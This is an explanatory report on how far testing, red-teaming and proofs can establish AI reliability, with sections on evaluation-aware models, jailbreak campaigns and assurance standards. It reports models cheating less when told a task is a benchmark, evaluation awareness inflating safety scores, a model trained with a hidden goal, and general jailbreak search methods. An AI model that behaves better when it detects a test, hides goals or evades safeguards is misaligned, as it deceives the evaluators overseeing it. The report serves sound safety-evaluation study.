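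Prior confidence helps even more with predictions about long periods of use. Salako (2025) derived worst-case probabilities for such predictions in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. For the assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the controller has no fault, a million clean tests give at least a 90% chance that the next billion commands will also be clean, compared with 0.1% for the observer with no prior knowledge. The difference arises because a controller with no fault never fails, however many commands it receives.

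Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that proofs and careful development are evidence for this "probability of perfection" rather than for a particular small failure rate. They also complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such records, a figure like 90% is hard to defend.

A proof that covers only some inputs can reduce the number of tests needed more directly. If it rules out failures for 99% of the requests in real use, the testers can draw all their tests from the remaining 1%. If 30,000 of these tests find no failure, the failure rate within that 1% is below one in 10,000, so the overall rate is below one in a million. Without the proof, they would need 3 million tests to show the same overall rate.

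The 99% has to be a share of real requests, though, so robustness proofs around a few test pictures hardly reduce the number of tests needed. Confidence in perfection is also impossible for a raw language model, because it could produce any reply. These methods are more useful for a small controller, or for a gate that checks a model's commands.

### When the tests do not match real use

The 3/n limit applies only to the mixture of requests sampled in testing. Suppose 30 of 3,000 failure-free tests were medical questions. Those 30 tests show only that the failure rate on medical questions is below about 10%. If medical questions later make up a fifth of all requests, the overall failure rate could be almost 2%, or 20 times the limit calculated from the 3,000 tests. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another,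 and that nobody knew how to convert results from one environment to another.

Tests also count for less if they tend to pass or fail together. Testers often write a template and generate many versions of it. If 3,000 prompts come from 100 templates, and all the versions of a template give the same result, the testers have effectively run only 100 tests, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.1%. Salako (2022) writes in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". Salako extends conservative Bayesian inference to give limits that do not assume independence, but assessors who use them will generally need more tests.

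A new version of a model needs new tests, unless someone can show that the change did not affect the behaviour being tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can raise the failure rate by any amount, so confidence returns only after the repaired software has run for a long time. Repeating the tests that prompted the repair is not enough, because the developer may have fixed only those cases. Testing version after version until one passes is also misleading. If 20 versions all fail slightly more often than the limit allows, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

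Random testing doesn't measure how often a model will fail under attack, because attackers choose their inputs. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might turn up only once in a trillion ordinary requests. Three billion random tests without a failure would correctly show that such failures are rare in ordinary use. But once an attacker finds the prompt and publishes it, thousands of people can use it on the same day. Testers can get evidence about this risk only by deliberately searching for such prompts.

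### Models that recognise tests

Tests of a language model can also be unrepresentative because the model recognises them and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They assembled 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether a conversation came from an evaluation. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

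The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice without being asked. They did not measure whether recognition changes behaviour.

The evidence on that question is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it describes as tentative, on a task where Anthropic's models often cheat. With an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 recognised a test of this kind, the test would therefore show only about a fifth of the model's cheating rate elsewhere, but this result comes from one added line in one environment.

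In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model less often mentioned that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

Two studies disagree on whether models behave differently when they write in their reasoning that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same either way. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* summarises research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models make such statements more often and that this inflates their safety scores. The effect probably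 depends on the model and the test, so an assessor needs a measurement for the model being assessed.

Developers do not always report how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. A November post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the company's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, internal evidence connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, the report gives little or no indication of how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction matters because, as Li and colleagues note, a model might behave worse in a test if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

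Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. If the other 10% are typical of real use, only 300,000 of 3 million clean tests count towards the 3/n limit, which rises tenfold. If the model recognises every test about a dangerous subject, the tests provide no limit for that subject.

Discarding the tests in which a model says it is being tested does not solve the problem. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that had learned to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often during tests. After they removed all detected mentions of testing from one model's reasoning, the model still used the hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. The remaining gap in a smaller model was 65 points.

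Another approach changes the model's internal activations. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* shows that this can make a model behave during a test as it does in use. But the experiment used a model trained to behave differently in tests, and outsiders cannot apply the method without access to the model's internals.

Developers can also build tests from real conversations by removing the last reply and asking the new model to write another. This makes the tests more realistic and harder to recognise. But when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, models' ratings still depended on which company's model had written the original, so a new model might notice that something is odd. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined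 to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. That was reasonable, since a clean result would have been hard to interpret.

### Forecasting from near misses

The 3/n formula treats every pass alike, although some prompts come much closer to causing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, to predict how a model will behave when it receives many more prompts. They measure the probability of a bad reply to each prompt, including prompts that got a good reply in the test, and then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

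Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of producing a bad reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase, the forecast is:

- 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 prompts
- 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000
- about 0.3 for the worst of a million.

A test with 1,000 prompts would probably have found no failure, but the trend indicates that a larger set will contain a prompt that often produces one. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They expect this pattern because of a result from extreme value theory: the largest values from many distributions follow a few standard curves.

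To check the forecasts, they chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 prompts asking about each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the true results. To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any useful instructions.

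The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. In a smaller and more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

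They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

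These forecasts have no guaranteed margin of error. The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests, and they came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model's replies. The method would also miss a secret trigger if none of the tested prompts contained part of it, because the ten highest probabilities would contain no information about the trigger, however smooth the trend looked. And if the model recognises the test, the measured probabilities describe only its behaviour in tests.

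Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, using real requests instead of artificial prompts. Developers could then update the forecast as use changes. They could also get a warning before the first serious failure, but only if the model approaches that failure gradually.

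## How strong is adversarial testing in practice?

Adversarial testing finds failures that random testing would almost never reach, but systems that passed it have often failed when a better tester tried. Many image classifiers, for example, passed their developers' tests and then failed other people's. Testers of language models usually look for a *jailbreak*, which is a way around a model's safeguards. A *universal* jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests. By December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

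### What a deliberate search adds

A deliberate search can move a classifier's score much further than random testing does. Suppose a simple image classifier's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, all with weights of the same size, and a tester may move each value up or down by a small fixed amount. If the tester picks the directions at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as one pixel could move it. A search that picks the worst direction for every pixel moves the score 3,072 times as far as one pixel could. Random choices would match that result about once in 10⁹²⁵ attempts.

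*Gradient-based search* uses the network's weights to find those directions. It calculates how a small change in each input would affect the output, shifts all the inputs in the harmful direction, and repeats. Without the weights, a program, now often another language model, can still try an attack and use the reply to choose the next one. Fuzzing is closer to random testing. It generates huge numbers of altered inputs and usually keeps the ones that make the software do something new. Human red teams are slower than any of these methods, but they can invent kinds of attack that nobody has programmed.

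Adaptive searches, which respond to the model's replies, find the most failures. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), researchers ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and most of the failures came from adaptive searches. Attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way hardly ever worked.

### Why a clean result is hard to turn into a number

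The 3/n bound assumes tests drawn at random from real use, whereas a deliberate search looks wherever the tester expects trouble. Its silence has to be judged by the chance d that it would have found a failure if one existed. If an assessor believed beforehand that a failure existed with probability q, the probability after a fruitless search is

q(1 − d)/(1 − qd).

| Chance that the search would find an existing failure | Remaining probability of a failure, if it was 50% before | Remaining probability, if it was 99% before |
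|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 99% |
| 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 90% | 9% | 91% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% |

Nobody knows d for a real campaign, because it depends on the testers' skill, access and budget. For jailbreaks of language models, the last column is the realistic one, given the UK institute's record. Even if a search with a 90% chance of finding an existing jailbreak found none, an assessor would still be fairly sure that one exists.

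Developers have largely accepted that some jailbreaks will remain. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement for two versions of one model, Anthropic says that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It says it aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

### What "extensive" can mean

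The number of attempts is easy to count but is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. In June 2026 Anthropic reported about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty programme, which pays people for jailbreaks. It estimated the total effort at around 1,000 hours. That is an average of about 36 seconds per attempt, so at most about a tenth of the attempts can have taken six minutes or longer.

Using more computing time also doesn't guarantee that a search will find every jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours.

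The diversity of attacks matters more than their number, since 10,000 variations on one idea mostly test that idea. The access testers have also matters. Participants in Anthropic's bounty could not connect their own programs directly to the model or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. OpenAI's outside testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see immediately how the filters had classified each message. Failing to find a jailbreak is stronger evidence of safety when testers have such advantages, but a jailbreak found with them may take an ordinary attacker much longer to find.

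Outside testers are also rarely independent of the developer. According to a late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, Google DeepMind paid its external testers and wrote the reports on their findings itself. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to an OpenAI model before release was two to three weeks.

Few testing campaigns have a stopping rule based on what they find. The UK AI Security Institute was still testing Fable 5 when Anthropic released it. Its researchers have published a tool, optstop, that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. This works for measuring a failure rate, but a search for a single unknown jailbreak has no estimate to stabilise. For such a search, a developer could commit in advance to keep testing until experts have spent a fixed number of hours without a new serious finding, and to restart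 the count after each repair.

### Image classifiers that passed their developers' tests

Gradient-based search can miss a violation that exists. Suppose the two-neuron network used earlier to explain proofs is required to keep its output at or below 1.9. It violates this requirement, since its output can reach 2. A search that starts at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1 finds that raising x₁ raises the output, and soon reaches a violation. If it starts at x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0, both neurons are off and small changes have no effect, so the search has no direction to follow. A quarter of the permitted square is flat in this way, and a tester who started only there would report that a gradient attack had found no violation.

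Several published defences had also seemed stronger to their developers than they were. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on missing or misleading gradients. New attacks that worked around this problem defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

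The lesson was to design an attack for each defence, but developers often did this badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although most of the developers had already tried attacks designed for their own defence. A developer who has worked for months on building a defence may find it hard to put as much effort into breaking it.

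Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a standard suite, AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the tester. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and for all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Using a standard suite makes results comparable and helps reveal careless testing. However, developers can still build a defence that happens to resist only those four attacks, so passing the suite is a minimum requirement.

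An attack gives an upper limit on robustness, because it may miss changes that would fool the network, and a proof gives a lower limit. For the standard CIFAR-10 networks with certified training described earlier, the upper and lower limits are 36.8% and 35.5% for changes of up to 8/255, and 72.6% and 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255.

The choice is harder for networks trained without regard to proof. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers keep more than 70% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about twice the certified accuracy above, but no verifier can prove anything close to that for them, so an assessor who needs a guarantee can't use the 70%. They are probably still more robust than the certified network, because adversarial training has held up much better against later attacks than most other defences, and AutoAttack would have to be missing failures on about a third of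 all test pictures for the certified network to be better.

### Safeguard tests for language models

Testers of language models usually attack a whole system, including the filters that block dangerous requests and replies. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large public campaigns against such filters. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so the company built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week. In about 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 people, four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. The two campaigns involved similar amounts of effort but had opposite results, although they tested different versions.

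The June 2026 campaign for Fable 5 concentrated on cyberattacks. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. This is good experimental design, because a jailbroken model that cannot do the task would otherwise look safe. The main results were:

- The public bounty produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked for a single task. Participants attacked an older model, Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to those of Fable 5.
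- A private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Identity checks and a short schedule limited the number.
- An automated attacker completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards.
- The testing company Trajectory Labs got the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, after five days spent adapting an approach developed on earlier safeguards. Two other companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, completed none of their tasks, though 10a Labs spent only about 20 hours on one.

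If testers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, 1,000 hours without finding one would let assessors conclude with 95% confidence that finding one takes more than 333 hours on average. But an expert can achieve as much in one hour as a beginner does in hundreds. Within a few hours, the UK institute's testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably through a complete one.

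Four private companies spent more than a month searching GPT-5.6 for weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch. OpenAI's own automated search had produced a universal jailbreak that worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After repairs, it worked on none. That result covers only one known attack, and the UK institute's discoveries show that it implied little about others.

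The two companies' results are not directly comparable, partly because they define "universal" differently. OpenAI first checks whether a jailbreak produces forbidden output on several examples, then tests it on longer tasks. Under the definition in Anthropic's launch announcement, a universal jailbreak must let someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. These definitions can't explain the whole difference in results, because some of the institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also worked on long tasks and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

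### Has it become harder to find a jailbreak?

The UK institute's results come closest to a consistent record because the same organisation tested systems from several developers. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from the news site The Decoder.

| System | Subject | Testing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system A | biological misuse | 10 minutes | universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed system B, released six months after A | biological misuse | over 7 hours | universal jailbreak |
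| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | cyberattacks | 6 hours | universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | cyberattacks | a few hours, then about two days | single questions answered, partial success on longer tasks |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | cyberattacks | often within hours, over several rounds | universal jailbreak in every round |

The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is progress, but it compares only two systems, both tested on one of the best-defended subjects. The institute's experts needed five hours for biological misuse on one model, but only ten minutes for another kind of request on the same model. The time for biological misuse also differed tenfold between two recent models from different providers. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, took 20 minutes.

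More capable models are not automatically more robust. Across the models in a public contest, a standard measure of capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work each developer put into its defences.

The times in the table also depend on the testers, who gain experience and write better software, so a steady trend could hide improvements in both attack and defence. The institute also had unusually detailed access to GPT-5.6, and it warned against comparing its hours on Fable 5 with its work on other systems.

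Counts of known jailbreaks avoid some of these problems. The security firm 0DIN tried the jailbreaks in its catalogue on successive Claude models. It found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7 and 11 on Fable 5, though it calls the Fable 5 count a minimum because its testing ended early. The decline shows that Anthropic has blocked many known jailbreaks, but it doesn't directly measure how well the models resist new ones.

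Robustness appears to have kept improving in newer models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6, after new automated searches and repeat tests of earlier jailbreaks. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Both are the developers' own conclusions. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the UK institute had no access before release to Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1. The institute's experienced testers therefore had no opportunity to raise objections before the release.

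### Disputes about what counts as a failure

Three days after Fable 5 was released, the US government imposed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on ordinary programming work.

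Later claims were harder to settle. Eduard Kovacs reports in *SecurityWeek* that Anthropic rejected one researcher's examples because some had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general public information. Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product, so an independent check would have been more persuasive.

The number of jailbreaks a test reports also depends on how it combines the verdicts of automated judges. The study of 7,826 harmful requests first counted a jailbreak if at least two of three judge models agreed. Its expanded version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), requires four out of five. If each judge independently had a 60% chance of calling a borderline reply harmful, the first rule would count that reply as a jailbreak 65% of the time and the second 34%. The change of rule would cut the number of borderline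 replies counted as jailbreaks by almost half without any change to the model.

### What testing can do that proof cannot

Despite these weaknesses, testing covers much more than proof does for language models. Kezins and colleagues could prove properties of only the last layer of a filter, while a red team attacks the model, its filters and its tools together. Testers can also recognise a dangerous answer that nobody had thought to define.

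Many of the faults that adversarial testing finds can be repaired. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. After government testers found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of merely blocking that attack. This is the better response because a narrow repair may leave closely related attacks open. Repairs help much less with open-weight models, because users can keep the old version and remove its safeguards.

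The main argument against relying on tests, made by Kezins and colleagues, is that red-teaming shows only that the attacks people tried did not work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns reviewers of safety arguments not to treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Taken literally, that warning is a little too strong, because a failed search by skilled people is still some evidence of absence.

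Future testers will also have better tools. In February 2026 the UK institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying it to Fable 5's safeguards and made only limited progress, but a developer whose tests ended in January could not have tried it. Models are becoming better attackers too, so one year's test results may be weak evidence of how well a system will resist attacks the next year.

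### Measuring how good the search was

Test results are more informative when they include the effort needed to find a failure. "Experts needed seven hours" is more useful than "we found one jailbreak", particularly if the report also describes the experts and their access. But finding a jailbreak may take far more effort than reusing it. If one takes 500 hours to find at $200 an hour, it costs $100,000, or $10 each if 10,000 people share it.

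A draft severity scale from Anthropic partly allows for this. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can use it, and how easily they can obtain it. A technique that needs months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps secret, scores zero on the last criterion, but it gets the maximum if somebody publishes it. The scale grades known jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how much effort it will take to find the next one.

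A developer can measure testers' ability directly with *planted faults*, hiding known faults in a system and counting how many the testers find. If they find 15 out of 20, they probably find about three-quarters of faults of that kind. If they also find 30 real ones, there are probably about 40 in total, with ten still hidden. To show with 95% confidence that a team finds at least 95% of such faults, the team would have to find all of 59 planted faults.

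SoundnessBench uses this idea to test verifiers, and Anthropic has used it to test human auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is useful evidence about the value of access, but four teams and one fault are too few to establish a detection rate. The method also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, though developers can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of.

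The third approach looks at how quickly testing is still finding new kinds of failure. Ecologists use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how many species they have yet to see, and *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing. The chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If the two successes in Anthropic's public bounty were of different kinds, the next attempt had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of revealing another. At the average pace, finding it would take about 500 more hours of work.

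This estimate assumes that future attempts resemble past ones, so it would not have predicted what the UK institute's experts achieved in their first few hours. It could still help a developer decide when to stop paying the same group of testers, because a long period without new findings suggests that they are running out of ideas.

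## What do the highest assurance levels require?

The top level of an assurance framework rarely requires a proof about the AI itself. Of three long-established engineering standards, one requires, at its highest level, formal work on the design, one accepts proof in place of some tests, and one recommends proof but allows developers to omit it with good reason. Most frameworks written for AI call for red-teaming, independent audits or continuous monitoring at their top level. The clearest exception is a 2023 proposal to require certified proof for the largest models, a requirement no developer could meet today.

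### What the levels grade

"Level 4" can describe a system, its developer's practice, the evidence, or the assessor's confidence.

Some scales grade the AI system itself, by its safety, autonomy or danger. *R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of built-in safety. At the lowest, developers have tuned a model to behave roughly as intended, and at the highest, its safety reasoning is "anchored in mathematical verification". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) uses four levels to describe how much work the AI takes over from people. At Level 3 the AI may operate with nobody supervising in real time, so a higher level means more autonomy rather than more safety. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels rise with the danger a system poses. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise them, ASL-3 covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

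Other ladders grade the developer's practice. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) has levels from 0 to 5 for governance, operations and auditing, and at the top, organisations can share assurance data and delegate audits to AI agents. *AgentStripes* (2026) grades the engineering maturity of AI agents on eight levels. *R-BED* (2026) grades individual safeguards:

- L0: the safeguard exists.
- L1: its design has passed a review.
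- L2: its measured effectiveness meets thresholds that were fixed in advance.
- L3: an independent party has verified the measurements.

A team that measures its own safeguard can reach L2 at most. No level requires proof, but L3 requires evidence beyond the developer's own tests, which are often the only evidence.

Scales that grade evidence are the most likely to mention proof. *SpecGuard* (2026) ranks evidence that a programming task contradicts its own tests. Its levels rise from a language model's opinion to automatically generated tests to a machine-checked theorem. The highest level adds a person who checks that the formal statements match the original task, which makes sense because a perfect proof of the wrong statement is worth little. By contrast, the top two levels in *Model Science* (2025) are both adversarial searches, the lower one without knowledge of the model's structure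 and the higher one with full access.

An assurance level measures how confident the assessor is in a finding, and that finding can be unfavourable. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor might conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company that advertises only the level of its audit has therefore not disclosed what the auditor found.

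### Security products, aircraft and industrial plants

The Common Criteria (2022) cover security products such as smart cards and operating systems, DO-178C covers aircraft software, and IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry.

| Standard | Highest level | Role of proof | Role of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | EAL7 | required for the design | required |
| DO-178C, with supplement DO-333 | Level A | permitted in place of some tests | still required on the aircraft's computer |
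| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | highly recommended | highly recommended |

The seven Common Criteria levels run from EAL1, "functionally tested", to EAL7, "formally verified design and tested". Formal work begins at EAL6, which requires a mathematical model of the product's security. The 2022 edition requires this model to cover the product's security functions, according to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), slides from the testing laboratory atsec. EAL7 adds formal descriptions of the interfaces and the high-level design, with a proof that the two agree. It does not require a proof about the code, so the proof of the seL4 kernel, which covers the code, goes further than EAL7 requires.

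EAL7 also requires the developer to test the product in more depth than EAL6 does, and the evaluators to repeat all of the developer's tests instead of a sample. The search for vulnerabilities is the same at both levels. A developer may add requirements to a level but may not claim the level with any requirement missing, so extra testing cannot replace the formal model. The 2022 edition was the first major revision since 2017, and Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) collects corrections to it.

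DO-178C sorts aircraft software into Levels A to E according to how serious a failure could be. Even at Level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, the standard does not require proof. It requires tests showing that every condition in the program can by itself change the outcome of the decision it belongs to. For an alarm that sounds when the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up, testers need at least three cases: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and not low with the gear up.

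DO-333, published alongside DO-178C in 2011, allows developers to use formal analysis for many of these checks, provided the method is sound. If a proof replaces tests that would have measured coverage, the developer has to show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. Developers must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about the source code does not cover the hardware.

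Meeting coverage rules of this kind shows little about how a neural network behaves. The program that runs the network repeats the same multiplications and comparisons with different weights, so a few inputs can execute every line of code while leaving almost all of the network's behaviour untested.

IEC 61508 rates techniques for four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Its 2010 edition recommends formal proof of software at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why and agree the explanation with the assessor. At SIL 4, a system in continuous use must have less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The standard rates techniques partly because tests can hardly confirm a failure rate that low.

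### Standards for machine learning

In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not consider the use of neural networks. They write that the newer ISO/PAS 8800, the ISO/IEC 24029 series and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 recommend formal methods for high-risk systems.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the most directly relevant standard because it explains how to use formal methods to assess a network's robustness. It sets no general pass mark, so the developer still has to decide how much the inputs may change and what share of cases must pass. A developer can get nearly perfect results by allowing only changes too small to matter, as the verification competition's camera benchmark showed.

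ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. Developers who follow it produce a structured safety argument, which a proof can support alongside test results and other evidence.

Fink and colleagues describe how these documents divide specification writing among three experts. A safety engineer first states what must never happen, such as a temperature above 60°C. A control engineer turns this into limits on the controlled system, and a formal-methods expert translates the limits into a property that a verifier can check. The three often have to repeat the process because each field uses different terms for correct behaviour. An assessor who sees only the final formula cannot tell whether it still expresses the safety engineer's requirement.

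EASA's guidance is still changing. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI. Separately, in November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, aiming to maintain the current level of safety.

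In its September 2026 summary, EASA lists the evidence it expects: clear requirements, verification and validation, robustness tests, control of training data, and monitoring in use. The amount depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. The summary does not mention proof, but proof could supply some of the evidence on robustness. *ForMuLA*, a 2023 study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, examines how formal methods could do this.

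EASA applies the same principle to the AI tools aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no approval if somebody independently verifies all its output. By that logic, an AI that writes proofs would need less scrutiny if a separate program checked every proof, while a verifier whose answers nobody checks would need much more.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI scale

The most detailed verification scale, which runs from 0 to 10, comes from Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safe AI. The right-hand column of the table below adds an example of each level.

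| Level | What the verifier provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no quantitative guarantee | a description of how the developer trained the model |
| 1 | ad hoc tests | experts try whatever attacks occur to them |
| 2 | a standard set of tests | a public benchmark |
| 3 | test templates filled in at random | 100 prompt templates with varying details |
| 4 | black-box fuzzing, which uses each reply to choose the next input | one language model attacks another |
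| 5 | white-box fuzzing, which also uses the system's internal states | a search for inputs that switch on rarely active neurons |
| 6 | as level 5, but certain to cover every input if it ran forever | the same search with random inputs mixed in |
| 7 | the same eventual coverage, starting where failures seem likeliest | a gradient attack that keeps restarting from random points |
| 8 | as level 7, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a limited time | the same attack with a known limit on what it has missed after an hour |
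| 9 | a sound upper bound on the probability of failure | a proof by α,β-CROWN, for which the bound is zero |
| 10 | as level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | the hand proof that a small network returns the larger of two numbers |

Automated red-teaming is at level 4, and Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above for strong guarantees. They consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof, because the program that checks the proof can be just a few hundred lines long.

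The scale ranks results by type of guarantee, not by how much they should reassure anyone. Human red-teaming seems to fit level 1, three levels below automated red-teaming, yet the UK AI Security Institute's experts have repeatedly found jailbreaks that developers' automated searches missed. Moving from level 5 to level 6 can also add almost no assurance, because a search that would eventually cover every prompt could never finish in practice.

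Similarly, a sound bound can be too loose to be useful. A proof that a system fails at most half the time would reach level 9, while three million random tests without a failure would not, because they show a failure rate of at most one in a million with only 95% confidence. For ordinary use, most buyers would prefer the tested system. The level therefore needs to be reported with the bound.

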